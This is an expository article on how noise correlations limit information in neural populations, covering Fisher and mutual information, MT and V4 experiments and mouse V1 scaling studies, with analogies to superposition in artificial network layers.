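# What noisy neural populations show about information in overlapping network activations

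## Measuring what a noisy population says

A population code is information that many neurons carry jointly, where each neuron responds to a range of stimuli. To learn how a group of neurons relates to the outside world, an experimenter usually shows an animal something and counts each cell's spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, in a short window afterward. The counts differ even when the same animal sees the same picture twice, and one cell's count leaves a great deal of uncertainty about which picture it was. According to Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2000) in *Information Processing with Population Codes*, the brain gets around this by encoding information in clusters of cells rather than in single ones.

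Artificial neural networks raise a related problem. A layer of a language model has far fewer units than there are properties of text worth tracking. If the model spreads many properties over the same units, anyone who tries to read one property also picks up traces of the others. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have studied how much one can learn from noisy, shared signals like these. Philosophers also ask what, if anything, makes a pattern of activity *about* one thing rather than another. That question is hard to state exactly without the neuroscientists' measures, so the measures come first.

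### Tuning curves and shared noise

Suppose an experimenter shows a monkey a striped pattern many times at each of several tilts and counts the spikes of one neuron in its visual cortex. The neuron's tuning curve is its average response as a function of the stimulus variable, here the tilt. For many visual neurons, the curve is bell-shaped and peaks at a preferred tilt. In the standard model, the response on a single trial is the average for that stimulus plus that trial's fluctuation. Averbeck, Latham and Pouget (2006) call this model "tuning curve plus noise" in *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*.

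In *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021) call a response noisy if it varies between presentations of an identical stimulus, whatever the reason. The variation may come from random chemistry in the cell, or from something entirely deterministic, such as interference from activity triggered by other stimuli or the animal's internal processing. An artificial network contains no random chemistry, but it can still be noisy in this sense because it can contain plenty of interference.

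Neurons also share some of their fluctuations. The noise correlation of two neurons is the correlation of their trial-to-trial fluctuations while the stimulus stays fixed. To measure it, an experimenter repeats one stimulus many times and computes the Pearson correlation of the two cells' spike counts. *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026) includes a recent example, calculated separately for each signal strength. *Correlations and Neuronal Population Information* (Kohn, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2016) reports that the average over pairs in the cortex usually lies between 0.01 and 0.2.

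Noise correlation has to be measured with the stimulus fixed. If the experimenter pooled trials with different tilts, the responses of two cells that both prefer vertical stripes would rise and fall together because the stripes changed. This similarity between two cells' average responses as the stimulus varies is called signal correlation. A pair can have a positive signal correlation and a negative noise correlation, or the reverse, and much of what follows depends on how the two combine.

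A decoder is any rule that estimates a variable from a pattern of activity. An experimenter can write one on a computer and run it on recorded counts, so it need not exist in the brain. A decoder class is a family of such rules. Linear decoders, which multiply each neuron's count by a weight and sum the results, get the most attention, partly because a biological circuit could plausibly learn and run one. Kohn and colleagues point out that the weights might correspond to the strengths of the synapses onto a downstream cell.

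### Linear Fisher information

How small a change of tilt could the best linear decoder pick up? Write r for the list of observed counts, f(s) for the list of average counts when the tilt is s, and f' for the rate at which those averages change as s changes. The noise covariance matrix Σ is a table with each neuron's variance on the diagonal and, everywhere else, the covariance of a pair of neurons, which is their noise correlation times their two standard deviations. Near a known tilt s₀, a linear decoder has the form

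ŝ = s₀ + wᵀ(r − f(s₀)),

where w is the list of weights and wᵀ(r − f(s₀)) is just the weighted sum of the departures from average. For the decoder to be unbiased, its estimate must move by one degree on average when the stripes turn by one degree, which requires wᵀf' = 1. Many choices of weights meet that condition, and they differ in how much the estimate jitters: its variance is wᵀΣw. A little calculus finds the weights that jitter least, w = Σ⁻¹f' / (f'ᵀΣ⁻¹f'), and the variance that remains under them is 1/(f'ᵀΣ⁻¹f'). Linear Fisher information is the inverse of this smallest variance:

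I = f'ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f'.

Large slopes raise the information because a small turn of the stripes then changes the averages a lot. The effect of noise on it depends on the noise's direction as well as its size, and two neurons are enough to show why.

Let each neuron have a noise variance of 1, and let c be their noise correlation. If the average counts change by a and b spikes per degree, the formula reduces to

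I = (a² + b² − 2cab) / (1 − c²).

The table gives its value for three correlations and three kinds of pair.

| Noise correlation c | Both averages rise (a = 1, b = 1) | One rises, one falls (a = 1, b = −1) | Only the first changes (a = 1, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| +0.5 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 1.33 |

Take the pair whose averages both rise. With independent noise the best decoder averages the two cells and its typical error is 1/√2, or about 0.71 degrees. With a correlation of +0.5 the two cells tend to be too high together or too low together, and on a single trial that looks just like a small turn of the stripes. Averaging cannot remove it, and the error grows to 0.87 degrees. With a correlation of −0.5 one cell tends to be high when the other is low, the fluctuations largely cancel in the average, and the error shrinks to half a degree.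 For the pair whose averages move in opposite directions everything is reversed, because the decoder now takes the difference of the two counts, and a shared fluctuation drops out of a difference. (In a large population, noise that moves all the cells exactly as a change of stimulus would has a name of its own, differential correlations.)

In the last column, the second neuron's average response does not depend on the tilt, so an experimenter who recorded it alone would call it uninformative. Yet a correlation of either sign raises the information by a third. For c = +0.5, the best weights are 1 and −0.5. The decoder subtracts half of the second neuron's response, which removes some of the noise it shares with the first. Adding up the information each neuron carries separately therefore does not give the information in the population.

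Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2014), in *The Sign Rule and Beyond*, proved a general version of the pattern in the first two columns. For a population of any size, if every pair's noise correlation has the opposite sign to its signal correlation, linear Fisher information is higher than it would be with independent noise. Noise correlations with the same sign as the signal correlation are sure to reduce information only when they are very weak. If the averages rise by 2 and 1 spikes per degree, independent noise gives I = 5, a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 4, a correlation of 0.8 brings it back to 5, and at 0.9 it reaches about 7.4. The noise moves both cells equally while the stimulus moves one twice as much as the other, so when the shared noise is strong enough, subtracting one cell's response from the other's cancels much of the noise but keeps some of the signal. This increase in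 information requires a correlation far above the averages that physiologists report, and the effects for realistic pairs are modest. At c = 0.1 the pair in the first column loses only 9 per cent of its information. Averbeck and colleagues found in the experimental literature that correlations in recorded pairs sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the information, usually by little.

Experimenters get the benchmark of independent noise by shuffling real recordings. They combine the first neuron's count from one presentation with the second neuron's count from another presentation of the same stimulus, which keeps each cell's average and variance but removes the correlation between the cells. Plugging measured slopes and covariances directly into the formula for I overstates the information, because inverting a matrix turns random errors into a systematic one. Kohn and colleagues describe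 a correction that works when there are more trials than neurons. A more cautious method is to fit a linear decoder on some of the trials and test it on the rest, which gives a lower bound on the information.

Linear Fisher information has two limits. First, it can be considerably smaller than full Fisher information, which also counts what nonlinear decoders could extract. Kohn and colleagues still defend the linear measure because one can always construct a decoder that attains it, and because the responses of the primary visual cortex to tilt seem to be of a kind for which the two measures agree. Second, f' is a derivative at one point, so the measure only covers small changes around a particular stimulus. Describing how well a population represents a whole range of stimuli requires a different measure.

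### Mutual information

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from observing another, in bits. For stimuli s and responses r it is

I(S;R) = Σₛ P(s) Σᵣ P(r|s) log₂ [P(r|s) / P(r)],

where the Σ's now stand for sums, P(r|s) is the probability of a response given a stimulus, and P(r) is its probability overall. Let an experimenter show picture A or picture B with equal frequency, and let a neuron fire on 80 per cent of the A trials and 20 per cent of the B trials. Before looking at the neuron, an observer is uncertain by exactly one bit. A spike raises the probability of A from 50 to 80 per cent, and silence lowers it to 20. The formula gives 0.28 bits, so on average the neuron removes a little over a quarter of the uncertainty, though it never settles the matter.

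Mutual information averages over all the stimuli, weighted by how often each occurs, while Fisher information is local to one stimulus. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke give this as one reason to regard mutual information as the more fundamental measure. A single bell-shaped tuning curve shows how much the two can differ. At the top of the bell the slope is zero, so a slight turn of the stripes leaves the neuron's average count unchanged, and its linear Fisher information is zero. But a high count is still good evidence that the stripes are near the preferred tilt rather than at right angles to it, and mutual information reflects that.

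Because of the weighting, mutual information also depends on which stimuli the experimenter shows and how often. If the neuron in the example stays the same but picture A appears on 99 trials out of 100, the observer has hardly any uncertainty about the picture to begin with, and the mutual information drops from 0.28 bits to about 0.01. A value in bits therefore applies only to a neuron together with a particular set of stimuli and their frequencies.

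Mutual information also does not assume any class of decoder. Suppose two neurons each fire on half the trials, whether the screen shows picture A or picture B. For A, they either both fire or both stay silent; for B, exactly one of them fires. Neither neuron alone carries any information about the picture. The average responses to A and B are identical, so a measure based on the difference between averages gives zero, and no cut-off on a weighted sum of the two spike counts separates A from B. But checking whether the two neurons agree identifies the picture with certainty, and the mutual information is a full bit. Real cases are less clear-cut, but Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke, as well as Averbeck and colleagues, discuss populations whose correlations differ between stimuli while the averages do not.

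This generality makes the sum hard to compute, because it requires the probability of every response pattern, and twenty neurons that either fire or stay silent already have more than a million patterns. For large populations, experimenters therefore tend to use Fisher information or the performance of a decoder instead.

### Features in a network layer

A layer of an artificial neural network turns each input into a list of N numbers, its activations, which can be pictured as a vector in N-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog", whose value the activations carry, usually along one direction of that space. If feature i has the value xᵢ and the direction dᵢ, the simplest model of a layer with M features is the sum h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x_M d_M. At most N directions in this space can be at right angles to one another, so when M exceeds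 N, some must overlap. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The overlap causes interference between features. If all directions have length one, reading along dᵢ gives xᵢ plus (dᵢ·dⱼ)xⱼ for every other active feature j, where dᵢ·dⱼ measures how far the two directions overlap.

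Interference plays the same role in this formula as noise does in a recording. A deterministic network always returns the same activations for the same input, so any probability about its states is a probability over its inputs. Across those inputs, a reading along dᵢ fluctuates around the value of feature i much as a neuron's count fluctuates around its average. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) supports the usual view of interference as noise for the network to filter out when features are rarely active and only weakly correlated. It also shows that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange their directions so that interference adds to the signal. As with the two neurons, whether overlap helps or harms a reading depends on how it lines up with the signal.

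*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) describes the information in overlapping activations as "scrambled and distributed but not destroyed", so a later stage can still access it, but only under certain conditions. When there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of feature values fit any given activation vector, and a decoder needs some further fact to choose among them, typically that only a few features are active at once. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim of recovery means little unless the distribution of the features, the tolerable error and the class of decoder are specified. A poor score for a linear decoder does not show that a feature is absent, because a nonlinear decoder might still recover it accurately.

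### How much, and about what

Informational theories of content start from the idea that a state is about what it statistically depends on. The mercury in a thermometer is about the temperature because its height varies with the temperature, whether or not anyone interprets it. If this is right, neurons and network activations may be about things in the same way.

Both measures in this section are of graded information, which a state carries by raising or lowering probabilities without making anything certain. On a stricter reading, a state carries the information that something is the case only if it guarantees it. No response in a noisy population guarantees anything because, as Averbeck and colleagues stress, either of two stimuli could have produced it. The strict reading therefore implies that the neuron that fires on 80 per cent of the A trials carries no information about the picture,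 which is hard to reconcile with how well one can predict the picture from its firing.

But counting shifts in probability as information, instead of requiring guarantees, makes a different problem worse, because such shifts are far more common. The same spike count changes the odds on the tilt of the stripes, their brightness, and whether the animal is awake. This also happens in any network with overlapping directions. Suppose dᵢ and dⱼ overlap by 0.3. A reading of 0.3 along dᵢ may then mean that feature i is weakly present, or that it is absent and feature j is fully present, and the reading raises the probability of both. A state has determinate content if there is a fact about which variable, and which value of it, the state stands for. Graded information does not obviously supply such a fact.

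Determinate content also doesn't require much graded information. If a fuel gauge sticks badly, its reading barely changes the odds on how much petrol is left. It is still a fuel gauge, though, so it can be wrong about the petrol. The number of bits it carries therefore isn't what makes it about fuel.

Computing Fisher information for every candidate variable and picking the highest value would not settle the question, because the result depends on the units of each variable. The formula uses f', the rate of change with respect to a variable the experimenter chose. Suppose both of our neurons fire more as the stripes get brighter, while one fires more and the other less as the stripes turn. With a noise correlation of +0.5, the table gives 1.33 for brightness and 4 for tilt. But measuring brightness on a scale with steps twice as large doubles its slopes and quadruples its information to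 5.33, which is higher than the value for tilt, even though the neurons have not changed.

Mutual information avoids the problem with units, but picking out the property about which a response carries the most bits fails for another reason. A response always carries at least as many bits about a detailed description of the stimulus as about a coarser one that follows from it. This method would therefore always select the most detailed description available, and no neuron would ever be about tilt. Two properties can also tie. If larger objects were always brighter among the things an animal sees, so that either property fixed the other, a neuron would carry exactly as many bits about size as about brightness. An experimenter can break the tie by showing the animal something small and bright, but the statistics can't determine whether the inputs that count are the ones the animal normally meets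 or the ones somebody could construct.

Neuroscientists are aware of the gap. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke refer to information about the stimulus rather than the stimulus itself, because a population may represent an attribute of the stimulus, a hidden event that caused it, or its probability in a given environment. One could conclude that a population carries different amounts of information about different things, that "about" marks only what an investigator is interested in, and that there is no further fact about what the population represents.

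Another option is to determine what the population carries information about from how a downstream cell reads it. Suppose the cell takes half the difference of our two neurons' counts. A change in brightness moves both averages equally and cancels out, but a change in tilt does not, so for that cell the pair carries information about tilt. If the cell takes half the sum instead, tilt cancels out and brightness remains. This method gives a definite answer where measuring bits did not, but the answer depends on the reader, and one cell could take the difference while another takes the sum of the same pair.

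## Monkey motion neurons: when pooling more cells stops helping

Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) of a monkey's visual cortex respond to movement, and most fire fastest for motion in one preferred direction. Experimenters test them by showing the monkey a field of dots that move mostly at random, with some drifting the same way, and the monkey reports the common direction. Puzzlingly, an observer who sees only the spike counts of one MT neuron can often judge the direction about as well as the monkey. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992) list earlier studies from other laboratories that compared neurons with whole animals on other visual judgements, including contrast, orientation and visual acuity.

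The monkey has many such neurons, so it ought to do much better than any one of them. If every neuron fluctuated independently, the average over 100 of them would have a tenth of the typical error of one. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, looked to shared noise to explain why the monkey doesn't do much better. They recorded from pairs of MT neurons simultaneously and found an average noise correlation of 0.12, which means that one cell's fluctuation typically predicts less than 2 per cent of the variance in the other's. They calculated that even a correlation this weak can substantially limit what a pool of neurons signals.

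### What an average can remove

Take N neurons that each have noise variance σ², and let every pair have the noise correlation c. The variance of their summed counts consists of N single-cell variances σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of cσ² each. Dividing the sum by N to get an average divides the variance by N², which leaves

σ²[1 + (N − 1)c] / N.

| Number of neurons N | Variance of the average, c = 0 | Variance of the average, c = 0.12 |
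|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ² |
| 10 | 0.1σ² | 0.208σ² |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 0.129σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.001σ² | 0.121σ² |
| Without limit | 0 | 0.12σ² |

The same expression can be written as cσ² + (1 − c)σ²/N. Each cell's fluctuation has a part common to the whole pool, with variance cσ², and a private part. Averaging shrinks only the private part, so the variance of the average never falls below cσ². With c = 0.12, the average over any number of neurons is never more precise than the average over about eight independent ones, and its typical error is never less than about a third of a single neuron's. Mazurek and Shadlen (2002), in *Limits to the temporal fidelity of cortical spike rate signals*, cite a similar range for correlations of 0.15 to 0.20, with the average only two or three times as accurate as one neuron.

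At 100 neurons, the variance is already within 8 per cent of its lower limit. *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code* (Abbott and Dayan, 1999) reports that estimates like these led Shadlen and Newsome to suggest in 1994 that accuracy would not improve beyond about 100 neurons.

Simulations by Mazurek and Shadlen show that pooling has the same limit for signals that change quickly. Each model neuron fired at 50 spikes per second on average. When the neurons were independent, their average rate stayed close to 50 and became steadier as more were added. When the correlation was 0.2, the average rate swung widely from moment to moment, and increasing the group from 100 neurons to 500 hardly steadied it. Mazurek and Shadlen then made the underlying rate rise and fall in brief cycles and calculated how well a detector could distinguish the cycles from a constant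 rate. With 100 independent neurons, it could detect cycles as fast as 576 per second with 76 per cent accuracy. With 100 correlated neurons, the limit was about 50 per second, and adding more neurons would not have raised it.

Shared noise should also affect the monkey's decisions, and Zohary and colleagues suggested using this effect to find out which cells a perceptual ability depends on. Suppose the monkey decides by the average of 100 neurons. If they are independent, each one's fluctuations have a correlation of only 0.1 with that average. If their noise correlation is 0.12, this rises to 0.36, because each neuron shares some of its fluctuation with the other 99. But a neuron outside the pool that shares noise with its members to the same degree would have a correlation of 0.33, so it would predict the monkey's choices almost as well as a neuron that contributes to them.

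### Other ways to read the same cells

The floor of 0.12σ² applies to averaging, which is only one way to read a population. Abbott and Dayan show this with a decoder that adds the counts of half the neurons, subtracts the counts of the other half, and divides by N. This cancels the common fluctuation and leaves a variance of σ²(1 − c)/N. For 100 neurons and c = 0.12, the variance is 0.0088σ², slightly lower than if the neurons were independent.

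Area MT contains cells that suit such a decoder, though Abbott and Dayan admit that the example may look contrived. If the dots drift in a direction between two neurons' preferred directions, a small clockwise turn raises one neuron's average count and lowers the other's, so a decoder can take the difference of their counts.

Adding neurons can keep increasing the information even if they all respond in the same direction, as long as they respond to different degrees. Suppose that every neuron has a noise variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.12. A turn of one degree raises the average count by 1.5 spikes in half the cells and by 0.5 in the rest. A decoder that averages all the counts gets a linear Fisher information of 7.8 from 100 such neurons and 8.3 from 1,000, so the extra 900 add little. But the difference between the two halves' mean counts also grows by one spike per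 degree, and the noise common to all the cells cancels out of it. With 100 neurons, this difference provides an information of 28. It fluctuates independently of the overall average, so a decoder that uses both gets 36. With 1,000 neurons the total is about 290, and it keeps growing as more are added.

For large populations with uniform correlations, Abbott and Dayan's result comes to

I ≈ N·V / [σ²(1 − c)],

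where V is the variance of the tuning curves' slopes across the population. As long as the slopes differ, information increases in proportion to the number of neurons, and a stronger correlation makes it larger. It stops increasing only when V is zero, that is, when a turn changes every neuron's average by the same amount. The calculation assumes Gaussian noise and a decoder that exploits the differences between cells. Abbott and Dayan leave open how a brain would implement one, and they note that correlations could make this harder.

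Real noise correlations tend to be higher between neurons with similar preferences. Abbott and Dayan also modelled this limited-range pattern, letting the correlation fall from ρ for neighbours to ρ², ρ³ and so on for cells with more distant preferences. With these correlations, a large population carries only (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) times as much information as independent neurons would, or a third as much when ρ = 0.5. But the total still grows in proportion to N, so in that case three times as many neurons make up the loss.

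Limited-range correlations greatly reduce coding accuracy in populations whose tuning curves are all alike, so when experimenters saw correlations fall after learning or under attention, they took it as evidence that the code had become more efficient. Ecker, Berens and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Noise Correlations in Populations of Diversely Tuned Neurons*, questioned this inference by modelling neurons that differ from one another, as real ones do. In their models, stronger correlations could improve accuracy. They attribute the improvement to a drop in noise entropy, which measures how widely the joint responses scatter. If each cell's variance stays the same, a stronger correlation confines the joint fluctuations to a smaller region, much as a round cloud of points shrinks in area when it becomes a thin ellipse. When they held the noise entropy constant, accuracy in very large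 populations did not depend on the strength or pattern of the correlations.

These results make it harder to explain why the monkey doesn't perform better. If one MT neuron nearly matches the monkey's performance and information grows in proportion to the number of neurons, a thousand neurons should carry far more information than the monkey's judgements reflect. The brain may combine its neurons' signals badly, perhaps by roughly averaging them, or the noise may include a pattern that no choice of weights can cancel.

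### Noise that looks like a change of stimulus

Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, identified such a pattern. In differential correlations, the noise covariance of two neurons is proportional to the product of their tuning curves' slopes. Adding this noise to whatever other noise the population has, with covariance matrix Σ₀, gives

Σ = Σ₀ + ε f'f'ᵀ,

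where ε is a positive number. One can picture the second term as a jitter in the stimulus. On each trial, the whole population responds as if somebody had turned the direction of motion by a small random angle with variance ε.

Since the weights of an unbiased decoder satisfy wᵀf' = 1, the variance of its estimate is now

wᵀΣw = wᵀΣ₀w + ε(wᵀf')² = wᵀΣ₀w + ε.

Every unbiased linear decoder therefore incurs the same additional variance ε, whatever its weights. A good choice of weights can reduce only the first term, and the lowest value of that term is 1/I₀, where I₀ is the linear Fisher information the population would have with Σ₀ alone. The smallest possible variance is 1/I₀ + ε, and its inverse is the information:

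I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀).

However large I₀ becomes, I cannot exceed 1/ε.

Suppose each neuron has independent noise with variance 1, and a one-degree turn raises the average count by one spike in half the neurons and lowers it by one in the other half. Then I₀ equals the number of neurons. Let ε be 0.001 square degrees, a jitter of about 0.03 degrees.

| Number of neurons | I₀ | Information with differential correlations |
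|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 909 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 990 |

With 10,000 neurons the information is 10,000/(1 + 10), or 909, under a ceiling of 1,000. The next 90,000 neurons add only 81.

The correlations that impose this ceiling are tiny. The noise correlation is about 0.001 between two cells whose average responses change in the same direction, and about −0.001 between two whose average responses change in opposite directions. Across the whole population, these correlations average almost zero. If the same neurons instead had a uniform correlation of 0.12, there would be no ceiling, and the information would be slightly higher than with independent noise. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from the average noise correlation whether a population's information is limited. The example also shows a limit to what Ecker and colleagues found,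 because very small correlations in one particular pattern outweigh everything else once the population is large.

The match between noise and signal has to be close. If the shared noise pushes the population in a slightly different direction from f', some set of weights responds to the signal and ignores that noise, although it may take a great many neurons before such a decoder gives precise estimates. (The counterpart in an artificial network is interference from a feature whose direction nearly coincides with that of the feature a decoder reads.)

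*Information-limiting correlations* makes the stronger claim that only differential correlations limit information. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, point out that the original proof covered only certain kinds of noise. They prove that if information approaches a finite limit as larger samples are taken from one fixed population, the noise must contain differential correlations. Recordings from a brain area are samples of this kind, but Moosavi and colleagues dispute earlier reports that recordings from mouse visual cortex show such a limit. The equivalence between limited information and differential correlations can fail if the population itself grows, for instance by producing new neurons.

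### Inherited errors

A noisy input can give a large brain area noise that closely resembles a change in the stimulus. Suppose an area of cortex gets all its information about the direction of motion from a much smaller group of cells, and those cells are noisy enough that even the best estimate of direction has a variance of 0.001. On some trials the input will look as if the dots had turned by another 0.03 degrees. The response of every neuron in the larger area then shifts by 0.03 times the slope of its tuning curve, which is the pattern of differential correlations.

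Further processing cannot undo this, because it can lose information about the direction but cannot create any. If the input carries an information of 1,000, the larger area cannot carry more, even with a million neurons, so its information has to level off as neurons are added.

The inherited error also makes it less clear what the area's activity represents. If the true direction of the dots is s and the error on a given trial is δ, the population responds as if the direction were s + δ. In the example with 10,000 neurons, the linear Fisher information about s is 909, but the information about s + δ is 10,000, because only the noise in Σ₀ limits the estimate of s + δ. A theory on which activity represents whichever of the two it carries more information about would imply that the area represents the direction its input indicates, rather than the direction of the dots.

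The two interpretations also differ on what counts as an error. On a trial where δ is 0.03 degrees, the activity is slightly wrong if it stands for the direction of the dots, but has no such error if it stands for the direction the input indicates. The monkey's reward depends on the dots, which might be a reason to prefer the first interpretation, but that reason comes from the task rather than from either number.

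### Why pairs of neurons hide the effect

Detecting the correlation of 0.001 in our example by recording pairs of neurons, the method Zohary and colleagues used, would take an enormous amount of data. A correlation estimated from T trials has a typical error of about 1/√T. After 1,000 trials the error is about 0.03, thirty times the size of the effect, and reducing it to the size of the effect takes about a million trials. Combining many pairs reduces this random error, but harmless correlations still make the effect hard to isolate, because pairs with similar tuning tend to share more noise of every kind and also tend to have slopes of the same sign.

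*A neural basis for the spatial suppression of visual motion perception* compares the noise correlation of each pair of motion neurons with the product of their slopes and reports a positive relationship. Differential correlations would produce this relationship, but so would ordinary shared noise between similarly tuned cells, so the comparison does not show how much of the noise limits information.

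Moreno-Bote and colleagues found that relatively simple decoders can detect the effect of differential correlations on information even when the correlations are too small to measure. The number of neurons matters for this method too, because in the example differential correlations reduce the information in 100 neurons by only 9 per cent, but in 1,000 neurons by half. Another approach is to work backwards from behaviour, because the ceiling on information limits how precise an animal's judgements can be. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* does this for two brain areas, estimating the strength of the information-limiting noise from the animals' thresholds after each area is inactivated and from the correlations between neurons and choices.

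### Redundancy that grows with learning

If shared noise limits perception, practice might improve perception by removing some of that noise. This has been a common view of perceptual learning, and an earlier experiment found that average noise correlation in visual cortex fell as animals learned a task. But as the example above shows, average correlation doesn't reliably indicate how much information neurons carry. *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026) instead tracks that information directly over weeks of training.

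Two macaques learned to distinguish horizontal from vertical orientations, and one diagonal from the other. On each trial, the monkey watched flickering noise images for 1.6 seconds, then looked toward one of two targets to report which of the two orientations was stronger. Electrode arrays in V4, an intermediate area of visual cortex, recorded an average of 34 usable units in monkey R and 83 in monkey G. A unit is the activity of one neuron, or of a few that the electrode cannot separate.

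The experimenters measured redundancy as the linear Fisher information in shuffled data minus that in the real data, so a positive value means noise correlations reduce the information. To make sessions comparable, they used the same number of units throughout each monkey's training on each task. They also computed a learning index from how closely the monkey's use of the images matched the best possible strategy and how well the images predicted its choices.

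| Monkey and task | Units per analysis | Correlation of redundancy with learning | Correlation of actual information with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, horizontal or vertical | 17 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| R, diagonals | 18 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| G, diagonals | 44 | 0.61 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| G, horizontal or vertical | 55 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

In all four cases redundancy started near zero and rose as the monkey improved. The average noise correlation fell in one case, rose in another and stayed the same in two. With learning, information increased in the real responses in three of the four cases and in the shuffled responses in all four. So the individual neurons had become more informative, but more of each one's information was also available from the others. Because redundancy was measured as a difference between two amounts of information, a general increase in information could have raised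 it by itself. The experimenters therefore also calculated the redundant share of each neuron's information, which grew from about zero to about half.

They explain this with a theory in which sensory neurons combine the incoming image with expectations. In this task, the orientation in one part of the image predicts the orientation elsewhere, and the orientation early in a trial predicts the orientation later. Once the monkey has learned this, areas involved in the decision can send an expectation back to V4, where it influences many cells. Each cell then carries some information that came from other cells. In a simulation of 256 neurons, learning raised the information in small groups of cells even though that in the whole population fell slightly. Learning would therefore help a brain area that reads only some of the neurons.

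The account also offers another answer to the MT puzzle. A single neuron in a trained monkey may match the monkey's performance because its response already includes information from many other neurons. Adding those neurons to the pool then helps less than one would expect, since much of their information is already counted.

The evidence for feedback is less direct than the evidence for redundancy. At the end of most sessions, the monkeys viewed similar images without having to judge them. Redundancy in these passive trials did not rise consistently with learning, although the recordings came from the same neurons on the same day. This counts against the explanation that learning permanently changed the wiring from the eye to V4, but the redundancy could still come from connections within V4 rather than from decision areas. The analyses also used at most 55 units from two animals. They show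 that redundancy can grow while a sample of neurons becomes more informative, which refutes the general claim that learning works by removing such correlations. They do not determine whether the ceiling for V4 as a whole went up or down.

Late in training, redundancy also increased during single trials. In three of the four cases it rose across the 1.6 seconds, and in the fourth within the first 450 milliseconds. If the proposed explanation is right, a V4 neuron's response near the end of a trial depends partly on images that disappeared a second earlier. The stronger orientation stayed the same throughout each trial, so the response carried information about both the image on the screen and the trial as a whole. An experimenter would have to change the orientation partway through a trial to find out which of these the response follows.

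## Mouse visual cortex: does information level off?

A ceiling on information is hard to detect in a small population, as the example with differential correlations showed, so experimenters use two-photon calcium imaging to record thousands of cells at once. They get a mouse's neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium enters a cell, which happens when the cell fires, and scan the cortex with a laser through a small window in the skull. The glow is an indirect and noisy measure of spikes.

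Three teams have used this technique to measure how information about gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) grows with the number of neurons in the mouse primary visual cortex (V1). Rumyantsev and colleagues (2020) built a microscope with 16 laser beams and reported that the information levels off. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues, 2021) came to the same conclusion from a few hundred neurons. *High precision coding in visual cortex* (Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues, 2021) found that V1 distinguishes tilts far more finely than mice do in behavioural tests. Moosavi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Stringer team's recordings and concluded that information grows without limit.

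| Analysis | Mice | Neurons per recording | Gratings | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumyantsev and colleagues | 5 | 1,031–2,191 | Drifting, 30° to either side of vertical | Information flattens beyond about 1,000 neurons |
| Kafashan and colleagues | 4 | 273–386 | Drifting in eight directions, 45° apart | Tens of thousands of neurons hold 95% of the maximum |
| Stringer and colleagues | 5 | 17,631–21,469 | Still, tilted between 43° and 47° | No levelling off in the recorded range |
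| Moosavi and colleagues | The same 5 | Samples from the same recordings | The same | Information grows without limit |

### Why per cent correct hides the answer

A decoder's accuracy at telling two gratings apart can't exceed 100 per cent, so it levels off whether or not the information does. A better measure is d′, the distance between the decoder's average outputs for the two gratings divided by the standard deviation of its output. The square of d′ is proportional to linear Fisher information.

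| Independent neurons | Square of d′ | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 69% |
| 400 | 4 | 84% |
| 1,600 | 16 | 98% |
| 6,400 | 64 | 99.997% |

Between 1,600 and 6,400 neurons, the Fisher information quadruples, while the per cent correct rises by about two percentage points. Mutual information also levels off here, because no response can provide more than one bit about which of two gratings was on the screen. When Kafashan and colleagues shuffled the trials in their recordings to remove noise correlations, Fisher information grew linearly with the number of neurons, but the per cent correct flattened out just as it did for the real data.

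### Two fitted ceilings

Rumyantsev and colleagues had between 217 and 332 usable trials of each grating, too few to estimate the noise covariance of up to 2,191 neurons. They therefore reduced each response to the five weighted combinations of neurons that best separated the two gratings, and calculated d′ from those. In shuffled data its square grew in proportion to the number of neurons, n. In the real data it fell behind, and they fitted it with

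(d′)² = (d′)²_shuffled / (1 + εn),

which has the same form as the formula for differential correlations. The average value of ε was 0.0019. At that value a population reaches half its ceiling with about 530 neurons and two thirds with 1,000, but needs 10,000 to reach 95 per cent. So even in this analysis, the recordings stop well short of the ceiling.

Kafashan and colleagues had fewer neurons but at least as many trials of each direction as neurons, so they could estimate the information without reducing the responses first. Over 16 sessions they measured how much each added neuron contributed on average, and fitted

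1/I_N = 1/(cN) + 1/I∞.

Here c is the information per neuron in a small population, and I∞ is the ceiling. If the formula is right, a plot of 1/I_N against 1/N is a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1/I∞. The plots were almost perfectly straight and met the axis above zero in every session, which implies a finite ceiling. I_N reaches 95 per cent of I∞ when N = 19·I∞/c, which came to tens of thousands of neurons. The paper's cautious estimate is 48,000, compared with published counts of 283,000 to 655,500 neurons in the whole of mouse V1.

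They also checked whether the estimated ceiling changes with the stimulus, as it should if it reflects what the animal can see. In two more mice, they raised the contrast of the gratings from 10 to 25 per cent. The recorded neurons clearly became more informative in four sessions, and the estimated ceiling rose in three of those.

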